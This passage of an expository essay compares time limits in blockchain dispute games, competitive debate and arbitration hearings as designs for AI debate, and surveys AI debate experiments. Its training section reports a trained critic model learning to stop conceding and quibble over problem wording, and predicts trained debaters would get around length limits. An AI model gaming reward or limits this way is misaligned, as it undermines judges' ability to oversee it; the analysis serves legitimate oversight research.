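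The method comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) traces it to papers by Uriel Feige and colleagues from 1988 and 1997 about a weak verifier who hears from two or more powerful provers, at least one of them honest. In 2011, Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum turned the idea into a practical way to check work done by outside servers. Arbitrum's original two-party dispute is close to their protocol. According to Alvarez and colleagues, the main differences are that Arbitrum's designers allowed for an attacker who can block messages and added a chess clock.

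*Refereed Learning* uses the same kind of halving to add up a list too long for the verifier to read. One prover states the total and the sums of the two halves, and the other points to a half whose sum is false. They repeat this until a single entry remains, which the verifier looks up. Canetti and colleagues mention AI debate as a related field but call its methods and goals "very different" from theirs.

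The parties can divide the disputed stretch into more than two pieces at each move. In Arbitrum's original system, a player could post several evenly spaced states at once, and an opponent who picked one of the pieces between them then had to divide it. A reply to *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, a post by L2BEAT, which rates the safety of rollups, suggests cutting the stretch into 4,096 pieces each time. Eight moves would then cover 2⁹⁶ steps. Each move would carry more data, but the players would have far fewer turns in which to stall.

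### Arbitrum's clocks

Arbitrum's first dispute system went into use in 2020. Each side started a match with the same base budget, which Arbitrum calls the challenge period, and a side that ran out of time lost. If an attacker can block an honest player's messages for a total of C, and the player needs D to make all the moves without interference, then:

base budget ≥ C + D

Alvarez and colleagues put C at about a week and D at several hours, so nearly all of the base budget is for outages rather than for computing the next move.

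L2BEAT explains where the week comes from. If attackers gained majority control of Ethereum and began blocking messages, the community might need one day to notice and five more to agree on and install a software change that penalises the attackers, leaving one day for the dispute itself. An attacker could also spread out the blocking to make it harder to notice. Delaying each of 35 honest moves by five hours would take 175 hours in total, more than the 168 in a week.

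*Protecting L3 chains from L2 censorship*, a post on Arbitrum's research forum, proposes a rule to limit repeated delays on networks built on top of Arbitrum, where the operator who orders transactions could hold back each message for 24 hours. Every abnormal delay would reduce the longest delay allowed afterwards by half the length of that delay. An operator who always used the full allowance could delay one message by 24 hours, the next by 12 and the next by six, for a total of less than 48 hours however many messages there were. The allowance would slowly recover if the operator behaved. Debate organisers could similarly shorten the longest permitted turn each time a debater took unusually long, but this would also penalise a debater who honestly needed two long turns.

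With one clock per side, a match lasts at most two challenge periods. A dishonest player can use up one by waiting, while blocked messages and ordinary moves use up the other. But the clock limits only a single match, and Arbitrum's first system let each party play just one match at a time. An attacker could enter under many names, with one entry backing a false result and the others backing the true one. The entries backing the true result would play the false one before any honest party did, and deliberately lose as slowly as possible. With N entries, the attacker could delay the verdict by roughly 2N challenge periods, so ten entries could delay it by about 20 weeks. Because this attack was possible, Arbitrum restricted disputes to somewhat more than ten well-known parties.

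BoLD, the system that replaced it on 12 February 2025, prevents players from losing on purpose. Each player commits at the start to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from every state in the computation. At each halving, only one reply is consistent with this commitment, so nobody can claim the right result and then defend it badly. Honest players can also build on one another's moves without trusting each other.

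Arbitrum's BoLD protocol gives each claim its own timer instead of pairing clocks between opponents. The timer runs while the claim has no rival, and the claim wins once it has gone unrivaled for long enough. Since all disputes run at once, the number of false claims does not affect the maximum duration. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* gives a challenge period of 6.4 days and a limit of two such periods, plus a two-day grace period in which a security council can step in, for a total of just under 15 days.

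Giving credit to unanswered claims would be risky in a verbal debate, because Bob could post his thirty examples and let the timers run while Alice worked through them one by one. In BoLD, an honest player can answer every false claim with a short, predictable move, and Bob has to put down money for the disputes he starts.

### Optimism's inherited clocks

Optimism kept the chess clock but attached it to lines of argument instead of players. Under the standard settings for new networks in Optimism's *Fault proofs reference*, which individual networks may change, each side has a base budget of 302,400 seconds (3.5 days), and a dispute can go 73 levels deep. The first 30 levels narrow the dispute to one block (a batch of transactions), and the rest narrow it to a single instruction in processing that block.

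Anyone can move for either side. Claims on a line alternate between the sides, so a new claim inherits the clock of the claim two levels above it, which came from the same side. This makes sense if the people on each side share an interest in the result, but Bob can play for both sides. Suppose he waits until the defenders' clock is down to one hour, moves as a defender, and then counters his own claim. An honest defender who wants to reply has only one hour left, even though Bob used up the rest.

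Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game* uses the term "freeloader claims" for some of the moves that create this problem. A freeloader claim does not change which side wins the dispute, but if nobody answers it, its author can recover a deposit that should have gone to an honest player. Honest players therefore have to answer it to be paid properly, and may inherit a clock with almost no time left when they do. L2BEAT describes the same risk on a network whose clocks start at only 30 minutes.

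The remedy is a top-up. If a move would leave the relevant clock with less than three hours for that side's next turn, the clock goes up to exactly three hours. With R hours left and a top-up level of e hours:

time available for the next turn = max(R, e)

A clock with one hour left gains two hours and a clock with four hours left gains nothing, whereas a Fischer increment of three hours would add three hours to both. Bob therefore can't build up a reserve by making quick filler turns. But once his clock is below three hours, he can take almost three hours over each remaining turn, much as he could under a delay clock.

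The limit on depth keeps this from going on forever. Let B be each side's base budget and M the maximum number of moves along one line of claims. Each move can trigger at most one top-up, and a top-up adds at most e, which happens only if the clock has reached zero. The two sides start with 2B between them, so:

total time along one line ≤ 2B + M·e

With the standard settings, the limit is 2 × 84 + 73 × 3 = 387 hours. Two moves have higher top-up levels. The level is six hours when the dispute first moves inside a single block, because a player has to run the block to record every instruction. It is 27 hours before the final check, to allow for a separate 24-hour challenge window when that check needs a large piece of data. These higher levels add 3 and 24 hours, which raises the limit to 414 hours, or 17¼ days. Players can't quite reach this limit, because the first moves come with full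 clocks and nobody can move after their clock runs out.

If only Bob stalls, the maximum is lower, because a prompt opponent adds little time. Each side makes at most 37 moves, so Bob can use up to 84 + 37 × 3 = 195 hours, plus at most 27 for the larger top-ups. Another reply to the L2BEAT post estimates that most moves in Optimism's game take less than five minutes and that the slowest takes less than three hours. At those rates, one side needs about six hours per dispute and would never need a top-up unless it inherited a clock with little time left.

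The formula is the same as for a Fischer clock, but here M has a useful maximum. Every new claim must be one level deeper than the claim it disputes, and at level 73 the players can only ask for the computation to be run. A player can still open side branches, which create more work for an honest opponent. However, each branch has the same depth limit and all branches run at the same time, so they do not extend the dispute beyond what the formula allows.

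Optimism's 3.5-day budget looks short beside the week that Arbitrum's designers allow for an outage. An attacker who blocked honest players for four days could win the game on time. Optimism waits another 3.5 days after a game before treating its result as final, and an official called the Guardian can blacklist a game. Its safety against a long outage therefore depends partly on the Guardian stepping in.

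### Deposits as a price on moves

A clock does little against an opponent who can afford to open many branches, so Optimism also charges a deposit for every move. Optimism's *Bond Incentives* sets the amount by depth. In ETH, Ethereum's currency, the deposit for a move at depth k is:

deposit = 0.08 × 1.09493ᵏ

The required deposit rises by about 9.5% with each level. The opening claim would cost 0.08 ETH under this formula. A move at depth 36 costs about 2 ETH, and a move at depth 73 costs 60 ETH. Following one line to the bottom takes about 691 ETH in deposits from both sides combined, of which the last four moves account for about 210 ETH.

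The deposits rise because replies get more expensive, and Optimism's designers wanted each deposit to cover the cost of a possible reply. They set the lowest deposit at about double the cost of a reply near the top of the dispute, and the highest at about double the cost of submitting the largest possible piece of data. If a claim turns out to be false, its deposit goes to a player who countered it. Otherwise, its author gets the deposit back.

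The deposit therefore mainly discourages false moves. If Optimism's rule applied to Bob's thirty examples, Alice would normally receive more for each false one than she spent replying to it, so Bob could not ruin her by adding more of them, as long as she could afford to wait for the money. The deposit does not discourage delay, because a move costs the same after one minute as after three days.

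Alice still needs the money up front. The side that moves at odd depths needs about 361 ETH to follow one line to the bottom, and the other side needs about 330. Arbitrum has the same problem, with proposed deposits of 1,110 ETH to resolve a dispute fully. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) argue in *Dave* that a rich attacker can exploit this. They report estimates that under Optimism's system the honest side must have at least 51% of what the attacker is willing to lose, and under BoLD at least 13.4%. An honest player with less than that could run out of money before it runs out of time, even if it is right about every claim.

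Deposits would also be hard to use in an AI debate. The organisers could make a debater stake tokens or training reward on each claim, but they would then need a verdict on every claim to know which stakes to return, and the judge usually gives one verdict on the whole question. Bob's side could be wrong even though 25 of his 30 examples were accurate, and taking all 30 stakes would discourage true statements as well as false ones.

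### Separating an outage from a stall

When a player misses a deadline, the referee cannot tell whether an outage stopped an honest player or a dishonest player refused to move. *Dave*, a dispute system from Nehab and colleagues at the rollup developer Cartesi, distinguishes the two cases by counting how often each claim runs out of time. They first compare two simpler rules, using T_c for the longest total time an attacker can block messages, usually one week, and T_m for the time needed to make all the moves in a match without interference, a few hours.

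The simplest safe rule gives a player the full outage allowance on every turn. In a match with I moves, a stalling player makes half of them and can wait for T_c each time:

longest match = ½·I·T_c + T_m

With 70 moves and a one-week allowance, the match could last 35 weeks. The rule has to allow for a week-long outage on every turn, even though the attacker can cause only one week of outage in total.

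A chess clock gives each side the allowance once. Each starts with T_c + ½T_m, so:

longest match = 2T_c + T_m

With the same numbers, the formula gives two weeks and a few hours. The paper describes the improvement as a fall from several dozen weeks to "one week plus a few hours", which is correct if only one side uses up its outage allowance. But the formula also covers the case in which Bob both lets his own clock run out and blocks Alice for a week.

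The allowance still multiplies if there are many matches. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had suggested handling several competing parties one disagreement at a time. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes how the referee finds the earliest step on which the remaining parties disagree, runs it, removes everyone who gave a wrong result and starts again. An attacker with many entries could prolong this almost indefinitely. Nehab and Teixeira instead arranged the claims in a knockout tournament, which halves their number in each round. With chess clocks, a tournament of N claims takes at most (2T_c + T_m) × ⌈log₂ N⌉. For 1,024 claims, that limit is more than 20 weeks, most of which is again an allowance for outages that could not all happen.

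*Dave* uses much smaller clocks and does not eliminate a claim the first time it runs out of time. Each side starts a match with ½T_m plus a grace period T_g of a few hours to a day, and a round lasts T_m + 2T_g. The referee eliminates a claim after it has failed to win its matches in K rounds. To make an honest player time out, the attacker has to block messages for at least T_g, which uses up part of the total T_c, so the attacker can do this in at most T_c/T_g rounds.

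Suppose the grace period is 25 hours and the attacker can block messages for at most 168 hours. Six forced timeouts use up at least 150 of those hours, leaving at most 18, too few for a seventh. A claim that times out seven times must therefore belong to somebody who is stalling on purpose, so the referee doesn't have to decide whether any particular timeout was honest.

The attacker could try to protect some claims by having others lose to them repeatedly. *Dave* therefore groups claims that have similar numbers of marks, so a claim close to elimination is normally matched against others in the same position. For 16 false claims in groups of eight, Nehab and colleagues calculate a worst case of about 17 days if no messages are blocked and 29 days if the attacker blocks them for the whole week. With more than four billion false claims, the figures rise only to about 29 and 47 days.

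A similar count could help in AI debate if different companies ran the two debaters and the organisers could not inspect their machines. The organisers could then forgive an occasional timeout but not a pattern of them. This would require a credible limit on outages and many debates, since a single debate would show no pattern. A developer that runs both debaters could check its own logs instead.

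### Paying to use up an opponent's clock

An attacker might block messages through bribery instead of taking control of Ethereum. About every 12 seconds, one participant, the proposer, decides which transactions go into the next block. The attacker can pay the proposer to leave out the defender's move while the defender's clock keeps running. Berger and colleagues calculated how much this would cost.

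Their game has T rounds, one for each block, and the defender must get N moves accepted. The defender has a total budget of D and the attacker A. In every round, the defender offers the proposer a payment, and the attacker sees the offer before responding. If the attacker pays at least as much, the move stays out. Otherwise it goes in. Only the winner of the round pays. The attacker has a winning strategy exactly when:

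A ≥ ((T − N + 1)/N)·D

To prove this, suppose the defender offers D/N in every round, which is enough for N successful moves. The attacker can let N − 1 moves through but must block the other T − N + 1 rounds, at a cost of at least D/N each. An attacker with less than (T − N + 1)D/N therefore loses.

Now suppose the attacker has at least that much. The attacker matches every offer of D/N or less and lets larger offers through. The defender can't afford N offers larger than D/N, so the attacker can block T − N + 1 rounds for no more than D/N each. With five rounds, two moves to make and a defender's budget of $10, the defender offers $5 a round and the attacker has to block four rounds, so the threshold is (4/2) × $10 = $20.

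For a real rollup, the ratio is much higher. *Economic Censorship Games*, an online calculator for the formula, uses 49,000 rounds, or slightly under seven days. A defender in BoLD may need about 60 moves, so the attacker needs (49,000 − 60 + 1)/60, or about 816, times the defender's budget. Berger and colleagues use 50,000 rounds, which raises the ratio to about 832. They assume that an attacker could steal about $10 billion from Arbitrum and would spend up to that amount, so the defender needs $12 million.

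The defender has this advantage because the attacker must pay to block almost every round, while the defender pays only for the 60 moves that succeed. Most of the advantage comes from spare time on the clock. If the defender had only 70 rounds in which to make 60 moves, an attacker could win with 11/60 of the defender's budget. Needing fewer moves also helps the defender. If each move cut the dispute into 4,096 pieces and the defender needed only four moves, the attacker would need more than 12,000 times the defender's budget, assuming the larger moves did not cost more to post.

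Some features of Ethereum make blocking harder than the basic model assumes. About 2% of proposers use standard software that orders transactions by fee. To keep a move out of one of their blocks, the attacker has to fill the block with other transactions, which costs about 60 times the defender's payment. Berger and colleagues therefore reduce the defender's required budget from the basic model's $12 million to $5.6 million. If 20 people could each add the move to a block, the $12 million would instead fall to roughly $600,000.

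The model leaves out a general fee that rises when blocks are full, and it is unclear how this fee affects the attacker's best strategy. The model also covers only one dispute. BoLD lets an attacker start several at once, with a large deposit for each, which could increase N and so lower the ratio.

The attacker in the censorship game must match the defender's payment to use up a single round, but in a verbal debate Bob can use up far more of Alice's time budget than of his own. Larger time budgets for both sides help the blockchain defender because the attacker has more rounds to block, but in a debate they could just give Bob room for more examples.

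### Why the same rules do less for verbal debate

The blockchain designs work because the parties can settle any disagreement about a computation by repeatedly halving the range of steps in dispute. They start from a state they both accept, so if the result is false, at least one step must be wrong. Alice's case against the software update can't be divided this way. She and Bob could agree on every test result but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, or they could disagree about several independent points at once. Bob can also change what he means by "dangerous" partway through the debate, because nothing holds him to one meaning the way a hash commits a player to one state.

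Halving also prevents some kinds of stalling without a clock. A player must answer the disputed claim with a more specific one, so Bob can't use a turn without narrowing the dispute. He can raise only one disagreement at a time along any one line of the dispute. He also gains nothing by holding back for the last word, because the referee runs the final instruction and doesn't need to be persuaded.

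A fair base budget is also much easier to choose for these games. The designers know that 73 levels mean at most 37 moves for either side, and they can measure how long those moves take. If they add enough time to cover an outage, they can make running out of time a loss with little risk to an honest player. Nobody can work out in advance how many tokens Alice will need to explain a fault in the update, so a loss on time would give the judge much weaker evidence of who was right.

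In some newer systems, the players hardly take turns. Base has contracts that let a challenger directly submit proof material against a disputed result. In 2024, Nehab and colleagues thought proving a whole computation this way would take far too much computing, but suggested using such a proof for the last step of a dispute. A machine can check the proof in either case. In the debate protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, however, the step left for the judge may require human judgment, and the judge can get it wrong regardless of how much time is left on the clock.

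## Timed argument between people: competitive debate and court hearings

Competitive debaters and lawyers argue about questions that nobody can settle by repeatedly halving the dispute until one checkable step remains. Both usually work under time limits. Debate leagues fix the length of every speech, while courts and arbitrators often give each side a total number of hours to use as it chooses.

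### Speeches and preparation time in policy debate

In US policy debate, an affirmative team of two students argues that the government should adopt a policy, and a negative team of two argues against it. At the National Debate Tournament (2026), a championship for college teams, each debater gives a nine-minute "constructive" speech to set out arguments and later a six-minute rebuttal. The other team asks questions for three minutes after each constructive speech. The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025) sets eight minutes for constructive speeches, five for rebuttals and the same three for questions.

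Each college team also has a bank of ten minutes of preparation time to use whenever it likes during the round. High school teams have eight minutes. The bank works like a chess clock with a base budget and no increment. In the college rules it also covers lateness, so a team that is ready four minutes after the announced start has six minutes left. When the bank runs out, any further preparation time is deducted from the team's later speeches. A team that overruns by two minutes before a nine-minute speech can speak for only seven.

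This penalty resembles the points that Scrabble players lose for overrunning, except that the team loses speaking time and the judge still decides who wins. It also keeps the round from getting longer, because a team that prepares for an extra minute speaks for a minute less. Speeches and questions take up to 72 minutes and the two banks of preparation time add 20, for a total of up to 92.

In online debates, the tournament gives each team a separate allowance of up to 15 minutes to fix technical problems such as a lost connection, and a team that can't fix them in that time forfeits. The rules forbid using these minutes for ordinary preparation, though an opponent would have trouble checking this while the connection is down. The high school manual is stricter, in that debaters who bring laptops accept the risk of equipment failure and get no extra time.

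In the preliminary rounds, a judge must hand in a decision within two hours and 45 minutes of the official start, or a coin toss decides that judge's vote. A team that expected to lose would welcome the coin toss, but the limits on speeches and preparation leave the judge at least 73 minutes to decide, which neither team can use up.

### Why policy debaters speak so fast

A debater who finishes a nine-minute speech in six minutes cannot save the other three, so the only way to say more is to speak faster. By convention, judges treat an argument as conceded if the other team never answers it. Their shorthand notes track each argument from speech to speech, which makes an unanswered one easy to spot. These rules reward a team for raising more points than its opponents have time to answer. Debaters call the tactic "spreading", a blend of "speed" and "reading", and by the 1990s it dominated the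 US school circuit.

The order of speeches makes it more effective. The negative team's second constructive speech and first rebuttal come back to back, with only questions in between, and the affirmative team then has six minutes to answer 15 minutes of argument. Suppose the negative team makes a point every 30 seconds, for a total of 30. If each answer takes 20 seconds, the affirmative speaker answers 18 and concedes 12. The speaker could answer all 30 by talking twice as fast. But if the negative team also doubles its speed, it can make 60 points, and 24 go unanswered. Neither team gains much from the race, and the judge has twice as much to write down.

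Real debates are less mechanical than this. A speaker can answer several similar points at once, and a conceded point may not matter to the decision. The affirmative team also speaks last. Judges normally disregard completely new arguments in the final speeches, which makes it harder to hold an argument back until the end.

Defenders of spreading say that it lets students test more evidence in the same time, that it teaches them to pick out what matters under pressure, and that both teams are free to do it. The audience is also specialist. Judges at the National Debate Tournament must have judged at least nine rounds on the current topic and published a judging philosophy. Critics reply that spreading shuts out newcomers and ordinary listeners, and favours teams with the money to buy ready-made arguments. The judges' expertise is also a weaker defence than it looks, because the tournament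 considers teams' preferences when assigning judges, so a fast team can rank judges who dislike speed near the bottom.

Treating silence as a concession, the convention behind spreading, is a poor way to find out what is true, even if spreading is good training. Students can reasonably agree to it for the length of a contest, but a judge who applied it to Bob's thirty examples might approve a dangerous software update because Alice had run out of time to answer them.

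### Attempts to slow debaters down

Some leagues have tried to limit speaking speed directly. In a one-on-one college format described by the University of Lynchburg, a judge who has warned both debaters about their speed may give both a loss if neither slows down. Judges who encourage rapid speech may be reported to the tournament director. A double loss removes the reason to match an opponent's speed, since neither debater can win that way. Each judge must still decide what speed is too fast.

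The National Debate Tournament sets no speed limit, but its evidence rules count it as misrepresentation if someone, for competitive advantage, reads a quotation so unclearly that others can't tell which parts the debater read. The high school manual bans "clipping", which means claiming to have read a whole passage after skipping parts of it. A debater who does this loses the round. After a formal accusation, the judge stops the debate to examine the evidence, and if the accusation fails, the accuser loses. That discourages teams from making accusations just to interrupt their opponents.

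Other formats change the speeches or the audience. In Public Forum, a high school format, no speech lasts more than four minutes, the final speeches last two minutes, and neither team may propose a detailed plan. The team that wins a coin toss chooses either its side of the question or whether to speak first or last, and the other team makes the remaining choice. A team that wins the toss and chooses to speak last may therefore have to argue the side it likes less. For its 2026 debates, the Reagan Foundation tells judges to act as average American voters and to lower the scores of students who use debate terminology.

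Fast speaking has nevertheless spread from policy debate to other styles, so shorter speeches alone have not ended it. In an AI debate, a token budget would remove the advantage of speed, because a debater that talks faster still gets the same number of tokens. But it would not stop a debater from draining its opponent's budget.

### Hours for each side in a hearing

Roman courts timed advocates with water clocks that each took about 20 minutes to empty. In *Stop Clock Hearing Procedures in Arbitration*, Monichino (2009) recounts that Pliny the Younger spoke for nearly five hours in a corruption case before the Senate in January of the year 100. He was initially allowed 12 large clocks and then received four more.

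The modern version comes from international arbitration, where the parties agree to accept the decision of a private tribunal of one or more arbitrators instead of going to court. Monichino, an Australian barrister, gives most of the credit to the German arbitrator Karl-Heinz Böckstiegel. The tribunal fixes the length of the hearing in advance, keeps some time for its own questions and normally divides the rest equally. Each side can use its share for speeches or questioning witnesses, and must stop when its time runs out. The method is now common enough that ICCA (2026), an international arbitration council, has a section on chess clocks in its collection of draft clauses for tribunals.

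A claim by the mining company Silver Bull Resources against Mexico shows the arithmetic. The tribunal sat under the rules of ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between foreign investors and states. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 5* (2025), the tribunal set aside 39 hours over six days, of which 30 remained after breaks, administrative business and submissions from the United States and Canada. It kept one hour for its own longer questions:

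time for each side = (39 − 9 − 1) / 2 = 14.5 hours

Each party could use up to two and a half of those hours for its opening statement. In a claim against Slovakia, the tribunal also gave each party 14.5 hours in ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 4* (2024). It counted five usable hours on each of six days, subtracted one hour and split the remaining 29 equally between the two parties.

Ordinary courts do this on a smaller scale. The Wyoming State Bar's *Judge Snyder's Trial Day Schedule* gives each side 180 minutes of a six-hour trial day. If the case also involves a guardian ad litem, who represents someone such as a child, the guardian gets 60 minutes and each side gets 150.

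The method has also worked in very large cases. *Anaconda v Fluor*, an Australian construction arbitration decided in 2002, involved more than A$1.5 billion and 241 witness statements and expert reports. The tribunal gave each party 75 hours in the first phase and 50 in the second. Together, the parties had an average of two hours for each of the 75 first-phase witnesses and 76 minutes for each of the 79 in the second phase. Monichino, who was one of Fluor's barristers, gives averages of 25 and 40 minutes, which do not fit the hours he reports. Under the clock, the lawyers abandoned the electronic document collection because it took too long to bring up a page. Monichino thinks the benefits of timed hearings greatly outweigh the drawbacks, but he concedes that there is little empirical evidence about them.

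Timed hearings usually need the opposite of the conceded-argument convention. In common-law courts, a lawyer who means to dispute a witness's evidence is normally expected to put the other version to that witness. If this rule had applied in full in *Anaconda*, each side would have had to question almost every witness. Monichino's model order therefore states that a party is not bound by evidence it leaves unchallenged, but must still question at least one opposing witness on any significant matter that the other side deserves a chance to answer. Under a similar rule, Alice could answer Bob's three best examples without conceding the other 27. The judge would then have to decide how much weight to give those 27, which arbitrators can do because they have read the written evidence beforehand.

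Tribunals also limit what a party can hold back for the end. In the Mexican case, each side could file a closing brief of up to 75 pages after the hearing, but needed the tribunal's permission to include new evidence.

### Charging time to the side that caused it

In both ICSID cases, time spent on cross-examination counted against the party asking the questions. This is a sensible default, because the questioner decides what to ask and when to stop. But an opposing witness can use up the questioner's time by giving long answers. Monichino quotes the arbitrator Jan Paulsson's example of a witness who is asked about working for a particular company and responds with the highlights of an entire career. Paulsson calls such digressions "a theft of time". Under the model order, the tribunal can adjust the time count if a witness is consistently unresponsive.

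Objections raise the same problem, and the rules differ on who pays. Suppose the parties spend 20 minutes arguing over an objection:

- Under Monichino's model order, the objector generally pays for all 20 minutes if the objection fails, and the party that resisted it pays if it succeeds.
- In the Mexican case, the tribunal could charge the losing party for a long argument or split the time equally.
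- In the Slovak case, an objection cost the objector nothing unless the tribunal decided otherwise.
- In Judge Snyder's court, each side pays for the minutes in which it has the floor.

The Wyoming rule is the easiest to apply, but it takes time from the objecting party even when the objection is justified. Not deducting time for objections avoids this, but would invite interruptions if the tribunal had no power to step in. Deducting the time from whichever party loses the objection protects the party that was right and needs little extra work, since the tribunal has to rule on the objection anyway.

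In the Mexican case, time lost to late arrivals counted against the party responsible unless the cause was outside its reasonable control. Long questions from the tribunal used its reserved hour, while short clarifications used the presenting party's time. An AI debate in which the judge asks questions could likewise give the judge a separate time budget.

A wealthy party can also use up its opponent's time without breaking any rule. Monichino imagines a respondent who calls four experts when one would do, so that the claimant has to question all four within the same number of hours. The arbitrator could give the claimant more time, or require each expert to present at least a summary aloud, which uses up the respondent's own time. With the second remedy, the arbitrator doesn't have to decide how many experts the case needs. In the software debate, the organisers could similarly make Bob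 explain each example on his own clock before Alice had to answer it.

### How tribunals grant extra time

An extension for one side can be unfair to the other. If Alice drops two witnesses to stay within her time limit and Bob overruns his, giving him more time penalizes her for planning well. Monichino therefore expects arbitrators to refuse extensions unless the parties agree or the circumstances are exceptional. His example of an exceptional circumstance is cross-examination that reveals a party's fraud, because the opponent would need more time to pursue it.

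Tribunals usually leave room in the timetable for smaller overruns. In the Slovak case, the tribunal could grant short extensions if enough hearing time remained. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 9*, for a 2023 hearing of a claim against Germany, the tribunal kept one day in reserve and was prepared to sit past 5:15 p.m. to finish with a witness. In the Mexican case, the tribunal could also revise the parties' allocations in unusual circumstances if too much time was lost.

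The main objection to timed hearings is that a party may not get a fair chance to present its case. Monichino answers that the parties agreed to the procedure and helped set the hours, and that "due process is not the same as endless process". Consent is a good answer for two companies that want a quick result, but a weaker one for the user of an AI debate, who has made no such agreement with the debaters and needs the right answer.

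### What a referee adds to the clock

A chess clock can count all the time in a turn against the player whose turn it is because that player alone decides when to move. In cross-examination, one side's clock runs while the other side's witness speaks. The clock doesn't show whether a long answer came from an evasive witness or a confusing question, but a tribunal can consider the reason and count the time against the other side instead.

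An AI debate could borrow this correction for false claims. Suppose Bob spends 20 tokens on each false example and Alice needs 120 to refute it. If the judge agrees with her, the 120 tokens come out of Bob's budget. Otherwise she pays for them herself. Let c be the cost of making the claim, r the cost of refuting it and p the chance that the judge wrongly sides with Bob. On average:

Alice's cost per false claim = p·r

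Bob's cost per false claim = c + (1 − p)·r

With a perfect judge, each false example takes 140 tokens from Bob's budget and none from Alice's, so a budget of 2,000 tokens would cover only 14 of them. If the judge is wrong a quarter of the time, each false example takes an average of 30 tokens from Alice and 110 from Bob. Without the correction, it would take 120 from Alice and 20 from Bob.

As with Optimism's deposits, the judge would have to rule on every disputed example. Arbitrators can make these rulings because they are experienced lawyers with days to hear the case. A weaker judge would make more mistakes, and thirty rulings would take up much of its attention.

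## Length limits in AI debate experiments

Researchers who run AI debates usually fix the number of turns and often limit the length of each one, as school leagues do. A debater that finishes a turn early loses the unused words. No AI debate experiment appears to have given each side a single budget to divide among its turns, as a chess clock does, or to have used an increment or a delay.

The existing experiments still help predict the effects of such a clock. If judges decide just as well after one exchange as after three, debaters have little honest use for saved words. But a debater on the wrong side has a good reason to save words if judges prefer long speeches or the last speaker.

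### Early debates about short stories

Early experiments needed a judge who knew less than the debaters, so researchers chose questions about a story that only the debaters could read. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words and says debaters could show the judge certified quotes from them.

According to Kenton and colleagues, Alicia Parrish and others limited debates to one or two turns in 2022 and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues later let the judge decide when to end the debate, but some judges ended it too early.

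Partly for that reason, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran their debates for three rounds. Both debaters wrote at the same time, up to 150 words a round, so the judge read at most 900 words. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The adviser could write up to 300 words a round, so the judge's reading limit was the same. AI judges chose the right answer in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies, and human judges in 88% and 78%.

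The models were bad at keeping to a requested length, and Claude sometimes exceeded it by 70 words. Khan and colleagues therefore asked for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150. The minimum ruled out five-word filler turns, but it also forced a debater with nothing to add to write at least 70 words.

Human judges got 12% of the debates wrong. In 67% of those cases the honest debater had chosen poor quotes, and some debaters repeated quotes from earlier rounds. A higher word limit would not have fixed these problems. In 26% of the wrong judgments the honest debater failed to answer its opponent properly, and more words might sometimes have helped.

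Part of the benefit in these debates came from showing the judge passages of a hidden text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that Zachary Kenton and others found in 2024 that gains were smaller on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where judges could see the relevant information.

### Three rounds before human judges

In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, a limit meant to keep human judges' attention. The judge therefore read at most 600 words.

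The human judges' accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points after they read a debate, while judges who consulted a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's votes after the debate raised accuracy further, to 62.5%, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. When groups of judges discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. After a 600-word debate, a second independent reader therefore seems to improve accuracy more than further discussion does.

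AI judges also read debates under the same limit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The paper's title, which says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, overstates the difference between these models and people. Carro and colleagues recruited people so that about half started with a false belief about the topic, leaving a lot of room for improvement, whereas most of the AI judges started much closer to the truth. When the researchers prompted half of the AI judges to hold false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 still did not improve.

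*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) also used three rounds but let the judge speak after each one. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over 121 claims about COVID-19, and the human judges held either mainstream or sceptical views about it. Across 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Each session took about 11 minutes.

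A flexible budget is useful when the judge can ask questions, because a debater can't know in advance which answer will need the most space. But questions may not improve verdicts much. In preliminary runs for *Debate Helps Weak Judges*, questions from an AI judge had no significant effect on accuracy, so the researchers left them out.

### Word limits during training

The debaters in those experiments followed prompts and were not trained to win. Training would make a debater more likely to get around a length limit, because doing so earns more reward.

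In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the solver's first answer had no word limit. The critique had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and so did the solver's rebuttal in versions that included one. A model that exceeded the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess, but this penalty did not change the judge's verdict.

At its best, the solver trained with a critic answered 74.7% of new problems correctly, compared with 72.6% when the solver was trained on the judge's opinion alone and 77.3% when it was trained on the correct answers. Results were similar under all three limits, so the critic gained no clear benefit from having 150 words instead of 50. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated the game, but the solver's accuracy remained steady.

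Instructions restrained the critic much less than the penalty did. The critic's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and raise only a single decisive error. Early in training, the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did and had learned to quibble over the wording of problems.

Kenton and colleagues concede that the limits can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error clearly. Limiting the solution also seemed to do harm. When they made a solver with no critic write in numbered steps, each with a character limit, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. They suspect the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

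A chess clock would make no difference in the simplest version of this debate, because the critic speaks only once and has no later turn to save any of its budget for.

### How much of a limit debaters use

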